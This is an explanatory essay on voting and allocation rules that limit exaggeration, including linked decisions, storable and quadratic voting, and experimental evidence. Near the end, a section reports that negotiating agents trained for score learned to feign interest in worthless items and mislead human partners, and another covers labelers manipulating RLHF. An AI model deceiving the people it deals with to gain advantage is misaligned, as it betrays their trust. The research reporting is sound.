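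Randomizing remains worthwhile when there are many parties. If they compete for one item, a contest in which the highest signal always wins does worse than the optimal rule by at least a fixed percentage, however many parties there are. This holds even though the optimal rule comes to resemble that contest as parties are added, because it randomizes over a shrinking range of merits. Parties near the top put a lot of effort into outdoing each other although they are almost equally deserving, so drawing lots among them saves a lot of effort and sacrifices little merit. If the number of items grows along with the number of parties, the organizer should instead randomize around the cut-off between winners and losers, where a small inflation would otherwise make the greatest difference.

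When parties report utility, their chance of winning can rise by at most η per unit of merit if nobody is to exaggerate. If exaggerating takes no resources, as with writing 0 instead of 0.6 on a ballot, η is zero and the organizer can do no better than a lottery that ignores the signals. An organizer can raise η by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, but some parties will then waste resources on faking it.

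### Changing values instead of reports

Demski argues that even if the organizer could read every party's values directly, a party would have an incentive to change its own values. Under the range rule, it would gain by acquiring the all-or-nothing preferences it would otherwise have pretended to have. He suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking may be real examples of this.

Unlike lying about its values, changing them can harm a party in later decisions. Consider a party with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for X, Z and Y, which wants X to beat Z. It can report 0 for Z and go back to its true preferences after the vote. If it instead becomes truly indifferent between Z and Y, it will have no reason to choose Z over Y in later decisions. By its original values, moving one percentage point of probability from Z to X gains 0.004, while moving one from Z to Y loses 0.006. The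 change therefore leaves the party worse off by those values if it shifts more than two thirds as much probability from Z to Y as from Z to X.

This protects against self-modification mainly when the party faces many later decisions. It is weaker if the party can reverse the change or alter who speaks for it. For example, a movement could recruit uncompromising members before the organizer reads its values, without any existing member changing their mind.

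The organizer could also assess values as of an earlier date, before the parties knew which rule it would use. Later changes in their values would bring no extra influence. The organizer must announce the date after it has passed, because a future date would encourage parties to change their values sooner. It would need good evidence of what the parties valued at the time, which puts parties with few records at a disadvantage. This method would also ignore changes made for good reasons, such as learning that a project is more harmful than anyone had thought.

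A more flexible standard is to count the values a party would hold after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them, excluding any change it made to gain influence. This allows for honest learning, but someone has to judge why a party changed its values, which is harder to verify than what it valued on a given date.

Demski also worries about the opposite case, in which a party loses influence by becoming more considerate. Suppose two parties agree to maximize the average of their utility functions, but the first has already come to value the second's original goals as much as its own. The average then gives the first party's original goals only a quarter of the weight and the second's three quarters. Averaging the original utility functions instead would restore equal weights and remove the incentive to avoid caring about each other before reaching an agreement.

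Whether this would be an improvement depends on why the first party changed. If it adopted the other's values as a step towards cooperation, reducing its influence for doing so is unfair. But if it now cares about those values for their own sake, it benefits when the other party gets what it wants, and using its older values would give weight to preferences it no longer has.

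## Can a limited budget of influence over many decisions keep reports honest?

When the same parties make many decisions together, a rule can limit how often each may claim to have a lot at stake. A party that exaggerates on one decision then has less influence on the others, as in the earlier case of one report covering 100 decisions. Such rules need no money and discard no resources.

### Ten decisions, five claims

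*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) develops the general theory and illustrates it with an example. Two parties, A and B, face ten yes-or-no decisions. On each one, a party is equally likely to favour either side, and getting its way is worth either 1 or 2 to it, with equal probability. The sides and values are independent across parties and decisions. The parties' combined value would be highest if the one with more at stake won every disagreement and ties were settled by a coin flip.

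A single decision can't be made this way, because both parties would always claim stakes of 2. With ten decisions, the rule can require each party to mark exactly five as high-stakes. The parties vote on every decision. If they disagree and only one of them marked the decision, that party wins. If both or neither did, they toss a coin.

If the parties disagree, a mark raises A's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. It turns a loss into a coin toss if B marked the decision, and a coin toss into a win if B didn't. Since they disagree half the time, a mark is worth 0.5 to A on a decision with stakes of 2 and 0.25 on one with stakes of 1. If A has at least five high-stakes decisions, every false mark replaces a true one and reduces A's expected gain by 0.25.

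A will often have more or fewer than five high-stakes decisions. If it has six, it must leave one unmarked, and if it has four, it must add a false mark. The average mismatch is 1.2 decisions out of ten, 4.0 out of 100 and 12.6 out of 1,000, so the share of decisions the rule forces a party to misreport shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that, in general, this share falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. For two-party bargaining, Zachary Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined rule whose losses shrink exponentially.

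Linking even a few decisions can bring most of the benefit. In the extended version of their article (2004), Jackson and Sonnenschein consider two parties who each value an object at 1 or 10 with equal probability. Assigning each object by coin toss yields an average value of 5.50 per object, while always giving it to a party that values it most would yield 7.75. The best rule for two linked objects yields 7.19, and the best rule for four yields 7.50.

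### Why the budget works for other problems

The main theorem applies to any number of parties and any finite list of options. The organizer starts with an ex ante efficient target rule that turns utilities into decisions. The parties face K independent copies of the decision problem, and each party's total utility is the sum over the copies. The organizer knows how likely each party is to have each possible utility function. A party reports one utility function per copy and must use each function as often as those probabilities predict, with some rounding. The organizer applies the target rule to each copy as if the reports were true.

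A can't gain on average by swapping two of its reports, claiming low stakes where it has high stakes and vice versa. The swap doesn't change how often A makes each report, so B faces the same mix of reports and does just as well on average. If A gained, the organizer could build the swap into the target rule and help A without hurting B, which is impossible because the target rule is already efficient.

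Jackson and Sonnenschein use this argument to prove that there is always an equilibrium in which parties never shuffle their true reports among the copies, and that its outcomes approach those of the target rule as K grows. They also prove that a party which is as honest as its budget allows gets close to its target utility whatever the others do, because the others have budgets too. Every equilibrium therefore gives the parties nearly their target utilities. This is much stronger than the results for single decisions, where one rule can have many equilibria with very different outcomes.

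The target can be to maximize the sum of normalized utilities, as long as each party uses one scale for all copies of the decision. Broad normalization does this. Narrow normalization rescales each decision separately, so it does not maximize any fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and the argument about swaps can fail.

*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects an error in the published definition of honesty under a budget. In its example, a party has three possible types, A, B and C, and must report each once over three decisions. Its true types are A, A and B, so it could meet the budget with one lie by reporting A, C and B. But if being treated as type C is terrible for a party of type A, it will prefer to report A, B and C, which contains two lies. The corrected definition therefore multiplies the number of lies allowed by one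 less than the number of types. The share of lies still goes to zero as the number of decisions grows, so the theorem holds.

Linking decisions under one budget reduces the loss from dishonesty but doesn't remove it. Hortala-Vallve (2009), in *Inefficiencies on linking decisions*, proves that linking a finite number of decisions can never achieve full ex ante efficiency. He also shows that if preferences are unrestricted, a rule can't respond to how strong they are, even if all it otherwise has to do is respect unanimous preferences. How well the budget works depends on what the organizer knows about the parties beforehand.

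### Saving votes and spreading them

A committee may not want to estimate how often its members have high stakes. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposes a simpler system in which each member receives one vote per meeting and can save it for later. Members decide yes or no at each meeting, and the side with more votes wins.

With two members and two meetings, everyone uses all their remaining votes at the second meeting, so the only choice is whether to vote at the first. Casella shows that a member should vote at the first meeting if the stakes are at least as high as the average stakes they expect at the second, discounted for the delay. If stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, this threshold is 0.5. Her formulas imply that storable votes then do modestly better than ordinary voting, scoring 84 rather than 75 on a scale where tossing a coin scores 0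 and always choosing the side with more at stake scores 100.

The members don't have to calculate the threshold exactly. Without discounting, any threshold strictly between the lowest and highest possible stakes gives a member more than ordinary voting would, whatever threshold the other member uses. Casella proves that two members also gain over any longer series of meetings.

Storable votes can leave larger committees worse off than ordinary voting, as they do with three or five members, two meetings and evenly spread stakes. A member who abstains at the first meeting may be the only one with two votes at the second. That member will cast both, even if the decision hardly matters to them, and may defeat a majority that cares more. Casella's results suggest that storable votes do better over a long series of meetings, and when extreme stakes are rare.

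*Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) gives voters a fixed number of votes to distribute over a list of issues all at once. Suppose two voters disagree about two issues, and each cares more about a different one. Each can win the issue they care more about by putting all their votes on it, whereas separate votes would end in two ties. Hortala-Vallve proves that with two voters, two issues and two equally likely levels of intensity for each issue, this system achieves the only ex ante optimal result compatible with the voters' incentives. The result extends to three voters if their stakes in the two issues differ enough.

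Voters in this equilibrium truthfully report which issue matters more to them, but not how much more. A voter with stakes of 1 and 0.9 casts the same ballot as one with stakes of 1 and 0.1. Hortala-Vallve also finds that the assumption of equally likely preferences is critical to this result. As voters learn more about each other's preferences, they have more reason to vote strategically, and there may be no equilibrium unless they randomize. He compares the problem to the Colonel Blotto game, in which two colonels divide their troops among several battlefields and each wants to avoid wasting troops where the other is strong.

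### Why the cost of votes should rise with their square

Quadratic voting gives parties a reason to show how much more one decision matters to them than another. Its main idea appears in *A Mechanism for Selecting Public Goods When Preferences Must Be Elicited* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1980), which considers a group choosing how much to provide of several public goods, such as parks and libraries. An organizer announces a tentative level for each good, and each party spends a budget of "influence points" on raising or lowering these levels. A party's votes on a good equal the square root of the points it spends there. The tentative levels become final if, for each good, the votes to raise and lower its level cancel out.

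If votes were simply proportional to points, a party would spend everything on the good where one vote helped it most. With the square root, v votes cost v² points, so the next vote costs about 2v. If one vote on good k is worth w(k) to the party, the gain from spending one more point there is

w(k) / (2 · v(k)).

The party should move points from goods where this ratio is low to goods where it is high, until the ratio is the same everywhere. Its votes v(k) are then proportional to w(k). In Hylland and Zeckhauser's procedure, each vote changes the level of its good by one unit, so a party's votes reveal how much it values one more unit of each good. They prove that the final levels are efficient, given the existing tax system, and that once the group reaches those levels, no party would gain by changing only its own votes.

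This procedure also normalizes the parties' utilities, because the squares of a party's votes must add up to its budget whatever the scale of its values. How much its values are rescaled depends on how strongly the party wants to change the tentative levels, so the outcome determines the normalization, as in a fixed-point rule. A party that is almost satisfied will still spend its whole budget, because it has no other use for the points. Its minor complaints can therefore count as much as another party's serious ones.

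Hylland and Zeckhauser's argument covers a party's best response to a single announcement of the levels, which the party treats as final. If the organizer keeps revising the levels, a party might vote dishonestly in an early round to influence later announcements. Hylland and Zeckhauser offer a procedure that seems to find the final levels in many cases, but they acknowledge that this process is not well understood.

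For yes-or-no decisions, an extra vote is worth a party's stakes multiplied by the probability that the vote changes the outcome, so the best number of votes is proportional to this product. Honest reporting is therefore best for the party only if every decision is equally likely to be close, much as the variance rule requires equally close races.

Suppose a party has 100 points for two decisions, with stakes of 8 and 6.

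| Decision | Stakes | Best votes if both are equally likely to be close | Best votes if the second is three times as likely to be close |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Second | 6 | 6.0 | 9.1 |

In the last column, the party casts more than twice as many votes on the decision it cares less about, so an organizer who interpreted its votes as stakes would rank the two decisions in the wrong order.

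Marks have the same weakness. In the example with ten decisions, a mark is useful only if the parties disagree. Suppose A is sure that B will oppose it on a decision with stakes of 1 but expects only a 40% chance of opposition on another with stakes of 2. A mark is then worth 0.5 on the first decision and 0.4 on the second, so A should mark the less important one. Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem excludes this case because its copies of the decision are identical and independent, so A has no reason to expect more opposition on one than on another.

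### Credits that are worthless elsewhere

Quadratic votes can cost money instead of points. If v votes cost v² dollars, a party should buy votes until the next one costs as much as it is worth, which gives

v = stakes in dollars × pivot probability / 2.

The number of votes now reflects a party's total stakes as well as their relative size, because a party can spend more money when it has more at stake and keep its money when it has little. But as with VCG payments, richer parties can buy more influence.

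Equal budgets of credits that have no use outside the system remove this advantage, as Braverman's tokens do. However, credits can't show that one party has more at stake overall than another. A party whose stakes in two decisions are 800 and 600 will vote exactly like one whose stakes are 8 and 6. The budget reveals which decisions matter most to each party, but giving every party the same budget is still a judgment about fairness.

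The same kind of currency can be used to allocate resources repeatedly. Suppose two parties, A and B, each have 50 credits to spend over 100 rounds, bidding for one object in each round. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins and gives up the credits it bid. Exactly ten rounds are important to A, and B can't predict which. A can bid 5 credits in each of those rounds and nothing in the others. To stop A, B has to bid at least 5 without knowing whether the round is important, and it has enough credits to win that way only ten times. On average, one of those ten rounds will be important to A. A therefore wins at least nine of its ten important rounds on average, whatever B does. If they took turns instead, A would win about five.

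If A also bids 5 in a round it doesn't care about and wins, it no longer has enough budget to bid 5 in every round that matters to it. A doesn't need to know B's values, and the organizer doesn't need to know anyone's. But if B could predict which rounds matter to A, it could win nine of them by bidding slightly more than 5 each time.

### Quotas, alliances and withdrawals

With a budget, part of the dispute becomes how large the budget should be. If the organizer believes that half of each party's decisions are high-stakes, each party gets five marks for ten decisions. A party that convinces the organizer that 70% of its decisions are high-stakes gets seven. Each extra mark is worth 0.25 or 0.5, so the party has a reason to exaggerate how often it cares, even though it will use its marks honestly. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that small errors in the assumed distribution cause only small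 losses. For yes-or-no votes where the intensities for and against are symmetrical, they also describe a version that doesn't need the distribution. Each party ranks the decisions by importance, and ties go to the party that ranked the decision higher.

Whoever sets the agenda can also make a rival waste its budget. Suppose A adds an eleventh proposal that would seriously harm B, while the number of marks stays at five. B has to leave another important decision unmarked or risk losing on the new one, and A benefits even if it doesn't want the proposal to pass. This resembles the earlier tactic of proposing an option that is extreme for rivals. Jackson and Sonnenschein, and Casella in her first model, avoid the problem by fixing the list of decisions in advance. Casella (2011) begins to study storable votes without a fixed agenda, in a simplified version where each member has regular votes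 and a single bonus vote.

With three or more parties, some may coordinate their reports. In the extended version, Jackson and Sonnenschein describe at least seven parties considering a long series of public projects. Each project costs 0.75, and each party values it at 1 with probability 2/3 and at 0 otherwise. The parties that claim to value a project share its cost. In one equilibrium, all but one of the parties claim to value the same two thirds of the projects, so the last party has to pay alone for any other project it wants. The group then builds only 8/9 of the projects, although nearly all are worth building.

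Jackson and Sonnenschein's remedy is to check whether the parties' reports look independent. If some parties' reports coincide too often, the organizer replaces them with random ones. Any group that still coordinates can gain very little when there are many decisions. However, the test relies on honest reports being independent. If two value systems really do place high value on the same projects, their honest reports would look coordinated, and the organizer would discard them.

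Jackson and Sonnenschein also let a party reject all the decisions together but not individual ones, because a party that could reject individual decisions could gain from false claims. In another of their examples, a seller and a buyer bargain over ten objects, and the seller has to claim that it is eager to sell five and reluctant to sell the other five. It claims to be reluctant to sell the objects that are worthless to it, which raises their expected price. It then withdraws the valuable objects, explaining that the quota forced it to call them unwanted, and so avoids selling them at a low price.

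If the decisions are spread over time, a budget can keep a party's reports honest only if the party also cares about the later decisions. A representative who expects to be replaced next year has little reason to save influence for a successor. Jackson and Sonnenschein extend their result to decisions spread over time, provided there are many of them and the parties discount the future only slightly.

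### Does dividing one decision into parcels help?

A budget may still be possible when the parties make a single, permanent division, because Jackson and Sonnenschein's main theorem concerns decisions made at the same time, and they point out that the linked problems can be different aspects of one decision. For land, the organizer could divide the territory into parcels and let each party mark half of them as important.

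A limited budget of marks doesn't help in the two-region example. Suppose the organizer divides each region into 50 identical parcels and gives each party 50 marks. Both parties value every parcel in R1 more than any in R2, so both mark all of R1. Every parcel is then tied, and coin tosses give each party about half of each region, which is no better than an equal split. Even with 100 parcels, each party's values still depend on a single ratio, and the marks show only which region it prefers.

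Jackson and Sonnenschein point out that linking decisions brings no benefit if a party's preferences are the same in every problem, because there is nothing to trade. Weaker correlation across problems can slow the gains or even speed them up. Full efficiency is possible with only two decisions if everyone knows that each party cares strongly about exactly one of them.

Parcels help when their values to each party vary for different reasons. One party might care about parcels with rare plants and the other about parcels with mineral deposits. If each of ten parcels is worth 1 or 10 to each party, independently and with equal probability, the best division that gives each party five parcels yields about 7.7 per parcel on average, close to the maximum of 7.75 without the five-parcel limit.

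The parties' values must also add up across parcels. A party that wants an unbroken forest may get little from five scattered pieces. It would have to place its marks on neighbouring parcels and hope to win them all, so its marks would no longer show the value of each parcel by itself. Larger parcels reduce this problem, but they leave fewer decisions to spread the budget over.

A party can also manipulate the boundaries, gaining influence by having the land it cares less about divided into more parcels. Suppose A cares mostly about the north of a territory and B cares only about the south. If each half has five parcels and each party has five marks, each party marks its preferred half and gets all of it. If A persuades the surveyor to divide the south into 15 parcels instead, there are 20 parcels and each party gets ten marks. A uses five to secure the north and has five left for the south,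 where B can mark only ten of the 15 parcels. If neither knows which southern parcels the other will mark, A wins a third of them on average. The organizer could prevent this by making the number of marks needed for a parcel proportional to its area, but then the parties would have to agree that area is the right measure.

A single irreversible division also leaves no chance to correct mistakes. In a long series of decisions, the organizer can notice that a party's quota was too small and raise it. If the parties divide a territory only once, a party with eight important parcels and only five marks has to accept the result. If one site contains most of the value for everyone, all parties will mark it, and their claims about the remaining parcels can't show who should get it.

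The parties could link the division to other decisions they will make together, so that claiming the site leaves them less influence over the rest. The agreement would have to be binding, since whoever wins the site would otherwise have a reason to back out. This arrangement also goes beyond the theorem, which relies on many similar decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein allow some variety if each kind of decision occurs often enough, but they leave open what parties can achieve by linking a few dissimilar ones.

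## Do people and AI agents exaggerate when a rule rewards it?

Researchers can't tell from a report alone whether someone has exaggerated, because a party that puts all its points on one region may not care about the other. In the laboratory, they solve this by assigning the values. They tell each player how much money each outcome will pay, so any difference between those payments and the player's report is a misreport. In the field, they need a second record of what people want, which they seldom have.

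### Adjusted Winner in the laboratory

Adjusted Winner, a procedure for two players, first divides the goods by the points rule. The player with more points, counted by each player's own reports, then hands over goods, or part of one, until the totals are equal. Transfers start with the good on which the two players' points are closest in proportion, which keeps the loss small. In the two-region example, A first gets R1 and B gets R2. A then gives B two sevenths of R1, which leaves each with 57.1 points. The egalitarian rule gives the same division, so players gain from the same lies under both rules.

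In a laboratory test, pairs of players used Adjusted Winner to divide two goods under three conditions, which differed in what the players knew about each other's values. When they knew these values and competed for the same good, their divisions moved towards efficiency, but only a third were envy-free, meaning neither player preferred the other's share. When they were less certain of each other's values, they bid much more strategically, yet twice as many divisions were envy-free and efficiency rose.

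In the remaining condition, the players knew that they had opposite favourites. They misstated their values greatly, but the divisions still came close to the maximum on both measures. Large misreports can cancel out when both players make them, although a player who stays honest against a liar loses value. Suppose A values the regions at 80 and 20, and B values them at 20 and 80. If both are honest, each gets its favourite region, worth 80. If only A lies, reporting 55 and 45, it seems to be behind, so B must give it a fifth of R2. A's true value rises to 84 and B's falls to 64. If B also lies, reporting 45 and 55, the points are level again and each keeps its whole favourite region.

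### Lying when it doesn't help

Some people misreport even when a rule gives them nothing to gain by it. Suppose a buyer bids for an object, a seller names an asking price, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. A buyer who values the object at 100 and faces an asking price of 40 pays 70 after an honest bid, for a gain of 30. Bidding 60 instead lowers the price to 50 and raises the gain to 50. An organizer can remove the incentive to bid low by paying each side a bonus of half the gap between the bid and the asking price. The buyer then gains 60 in total from either bid, so bidding low has no benefit and risks losing the trade.

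*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports an experiment with bonuses that can make honesty the best choice whatever the other side does. Players persistently shaded their bids anyway. Earlier experimenters had concluded that, in the short term, people were too inclined to misrepresent their values for bonuses to work at a reasonable cost. Proving that honesty is best may therefore not be enough to make people honest, at least until they trust the proof.

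People sometimes stay honest even when a rule rewards exaggeration, because the profitable lie is hard to find. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* describes laboratory elections in which voters preferred candidates closer to their assigned position on a line. Rational-choice theory predicted individual votes very well in one-round and approval elections but poorly in two-round elections. The paper's explanation is that voters behave strategically when the calculation is not too demanding, and otherwise use simple rules of thumb or vote sincerely. Finding the best ballot under the range rule often requires only a threshold, while under the variance rule it requires weighing all the possible close races against each other. Ordinary voters may therefore exaggerate less under the variance rule than the theory predicts, but a representative with a computer can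 do the calculation without difficulty.

Storable votes, which committee members can save for later decisions, also demand some calculation. In equilibrium, a member casts more votes the more they care about a decision, with a cut-off for each additional vote. Casella et al. (2006) tested in the laboratory whether people could do this well enough for the system to work. Individual choices did not follow the predicted cut-offs very closely, but the groups' efficiency matched the theory almost perfectly in every treatment. This fits Casella's theoretical result that a member of a two-person committee can miss the ideal cut-off and still gain. The experiment is good evidence for budgets of influence because it suggests that members don't have to be skilled strategists.

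### Course seats at Harvard Business School

The most informative field evidence comes from Harvard Business School, where students competed for places on courses through a draft. They submitted rankings and then received courses in turns. Budish and Cantillon (2012) studied this draft in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, using theory and field data. Unusually, they had the students' true preferences as well as their strategic reports, so they could compare the two directly.

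Students have a reason to rank popular courses too high. Suppose a student values course X at 60 and course Y at 40, but Y fills up in the first round while X still has places in the second. A student who ranks X first misses Y, while one who ranks Y first gets both. The second student exaggerates how much they want Y, much as a party with a fixed number of votes to divide among decisions may put more on one it cares less about because that contest is closer.

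If many students do this, popular courses fill even faster, partly with students who preferred other courses. Budish and Cantillon, in *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, an earlier presentation of the study, predicted this congestion and found it in the data. They also argued that the incentive doesn't vanish in a large market. In the example above, the incentive depends on which courses fill early, even if no single student has much influence over that.

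The students' manipulation caused a significant loss of welfare. But Budish and Cantillon also compared the draft with random serial dictatorship, a strategy-proof rule under which students choose in random order and each takes a complete schedule at once. Expected welfare was higher under the draft, even with the manipulation. Under serial dictatorship, a student who chooses early can take the last seat in a course she barely wants, leaving none for a later student who wants that course most. In the draft, everyone gets a first course before anyone gets a second. Budish and Cantillon conclude that this fairness explains the draft's good performance, and they designed a new draft that reduces the welfare loss from strategic behaviour. As in the two-region example with Partial Allocation, the parties did better under a rule that allowed some dishonesty than under an available rule that prevented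 it.

### Score ballots in French elections

When voters score candidates and the highest total wins, theory predicts that voters in a large election will give each candidate either the top or the bottom score. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of score voting during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. Of the 4,319 voters invited at five polling stations, 2,340 took part. Each filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot for the ten candidates. The scores ran from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1 to 1 in Louvigny, and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

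The table shows how the voters' grades were distributed. The second row is an average over the figures for the ten candidates.

| Scale | Lowest grade | Between the ends | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| −1 to 1 | 39% | 40% | 21% |
| 0 to 20 | 42% | 55% | 3% |

These figures are shares of grades rather than ballots, but they limit how many voters could have used only the ends of the scale. In Strasbourg, 2.9% of grades were 20, the highest possible. With ten candidates, that is an average of 0.29 per ballot, so at least 70% of ballots gave nobody the highest grade. A strategic voter would not want to cast such a ballot, because it uses less than its full influence. In Saint-Étienne, about 53% of voters gave the middle grade to at least one candidate they approved on the other ballot, so they did not use only the ends of the scale either.

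Voters may have graded candidates as a teacher would, because French schools use the same 0 to 20 scale, often with 10 as the pass mark. About two thirds of all grades were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. Range normalization would stretch each cautious ballot to the full scale, so a voter who gave their favourite only 15 would not lose influence to one who gave theirs 20.

Many of the extreme grades were probably sincere. On the scale from 0 to 2, 13% of voters gave Marine Le Pen the middle grade, and 39% gave it to François Bayrou. A voter following the all-or-nothing strategy would give it to neither. The difference fits Baujard and colleagues' description of Le Pen as a candidate whom some voters strongly support and most others reject, and of Bayrou as one whom many voters like moderately. However, not all the zeros express rejection, because the organizers counted a blank as 0.

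Voters also responded to the labels on the scale. When the grades ran from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, the average rose by 46% after adjusting for the shift, although adding the same constant to every grade should make no difference. Part of the rise comes from counting blanks as 0, which is the lowest grade on one scale and the middle grade on the other. But blanks can't explain why the share of highest grades for the Green candidate, Eva Joly, rose from 8% to 20%. Baujard and colleagues suggest that many voters saw the only positive grade as the only way to support someone. On the −1 to 1 scale, Le Pen fell from fifth place to eighth, behind three minor candidates who each received the highest grade less often than she did. Whoever chooses the labels can therefore affect the result without anyone misreporting.

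The comparison between towns depends on heavy statistical corrections. Conservative voters were less willing to take part, so Baujard and colleagues used the 1,294 participants who gave a usable answer about their official vote and weighted them to match the national result. Each Le Pen voter in Strasbourg counted 4.67 times. But *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* supports the idea that feelings about real candidates caused the differences between scales. It compares the field trial with a laboratory election in which money determined the voters' preferences, and the laboratory voters used the different scales in similar ways. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) examines negative grades and scale length again, using a further trial during the 2017 election.

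None of this shows how people would score candidates if the scores counted. The participants were asked to treat the experimental vote like a real one, but it could not affect who became president. *Not-so-strategic voters*, by Baujard and Lebon, examines a binding vote, the official two-round vote in 2017. Less than 7% of votes were both insincere and strategic. When expressing a preference meant giving up any influence on the result, voters were twice as likely to express it as to vote strategically. In a large electorate, one vote hardly ever matters, so a voter loses almost nothing by being honest, whereas a party that is one of five has much more to lose.

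### Negotiating agents that feign interest

An early experiment with AI agents shows that a program can learn to misstate its values without anyone designing it to. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to divide five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging written messages. Each side had its own private values for the items, and these values always added up to 10, as in the points rule. If they failed to agree, both sides scored zero.

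The first version of the agent imitated 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues improved it in two ways. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for its score in practice negotiations against a fixed copy of the first version. They also used "rollouts", in which the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

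Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their agents feigned interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a concession. In one example, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, while four books and a ball were worth nothing to it. The agent first asked its human partner for everything except the ball. When the partner refused, the agent said that it needed the hats and that the partner could have the rest. The partner accepted, and the agent scored 10 points to the partner's 6.

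This division also had the highest possible total, so the feint did not reduce the combined score. It may have affected how the two shared the gains. If they had taken one hat each, the partner would have scored 8 and the agent 5. By seeming to give up four books, the agent appeared to have already compromised.

Lewis and colleagues explain why training an agent for a high score could lead it to deceive. The people in the original negotiations were generally honest, so an agent that only imitates them is unlikely to write a deceptive message, but one that chooses messages by their expected score will do so whenever deception seems likely to score higher.

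Against people, however, the hardest bargainer gained little from its tactics.

| Agent | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Agent's score when they agreed | Agent's average score, counting failures as 0 | Human partner's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| With rollouts | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
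| With both | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The agent with both improvements got the best deals but did no better on average than the imitating agent, because its human partners often preferred no deal to giving in. Its stubbornness mainly reduced what the partners got. It had averaged 8.3 in practice games against the imitating agent, where it learned to exploit an opponent that rarely walked away, but people walked away more often. These figures measure hard bargaining in general. Lewis and colleagues give examples of feigned interest but do not report how often each version used it or how much it gained by doing so.

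The agents were small networks that learned a single game. A current language model has already learned a great deal about bargaining, and its developers may have trained it to be honest. We therefore can't tell from the 2017 results whether such a model would misreport without prompting, whether more capable models do so more often, or whether it would still follow an instruction to be honest when lying was rewarded. The results do show that rewarding an agent only for its party's share can be enough to produce deception.

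### Misreporting to a system in training

The parties can also be the people whose feedback trains an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of outputs. The developer uses their choices to estimate how much reward each possible output deserves, then trains the system to produce outputs with high reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if labelers with different values answer strategically to influence the finished system.

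In their model, every output has known features, such as length or political slant, and each labeler has a weight for each feature. An output's reward to a labeler is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. The aim is to maximize the average reward over all k labelers. If two outputs have rewards of r and r′, a labeler prefers the first with probability

exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(r′)).

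The algorithm infers how much is at stake for labelers from how consistently they choose, even though they report no utility numbers. A reward difference of 1 leads a labeler to choose the better output 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 raises this to 95%. A labeler whose real difference is 1 can therefore triple their apparent stakes by choosing the better output 95% of the time.

Labelers can also misstate how they weigh different features. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two labelers, one who cares only about feature 1 and one who cares only about feature 2, and a system that can produce output a or b. The first labeler could pretend to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1.

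| Output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total reward, honest reports | Total reward, after the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The system switches from a to b. The first labeler's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to zero. Rescaling doesn't prevent this. If the algorithm gave every labeler's list of weights the same length, in the geometric sense, the totals after the misreport would be 0.50 for a and 0.53 for b, so b would still win. (This last calculation is not from the article.)

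Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples like this to prove that two recent methods for learning from diverse labelers are not strategy-proof. One maximizes a cautious estimate of the average reward, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler. For the first method, they prove that a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. They also cite Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's finding that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, which gives labelers another reason to misreport.

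Preventing all manipulation can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategy-proof RLHF method would also define a strategy-proof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a method must either always follow the same labeler or choose between two fixed outputs. With k labelers, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. For example, suppose nine of ten labelers value X at 1 and Y at 0, while the tenth values X at 0.99 and Y at 1. If the method follows the tenth labeler, it chooses Y, with an average reward of 0.1 instead of 0.999. Following one labeler reduces the average reward only slightly when everyone wants similar things.

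The Pessimistic Median of MLEs is designed to do better by restricting the problem and accepting a small incentive to lie. It uses each labeler's comparisons to compute a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of that labeler's weights, which is the set of weights that makes the observed choices most probable. It then puts a margin of error around each estimate and takes the median weight for each feature separately. Finally, it chooses the behaviour that does best when each behaviour is judged by the least favourable medians within those margins.

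A median is hard to manipulate by exaggerating. If three labelers give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5. Any exaggeration by the third labeler would raise the average, but even a claimed weight of 100 would leave the median at 0.5. The third labeler could change the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would lower it.

To make this work with several features, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can vary each feature independently over some range. The example with a and b doesn't meet this condition, because more of feature 1 means less of feature 2. Dividing a resource among three or more parties doesn't meet it either if each party's share is a feature, because the shares have to add up to the whole.

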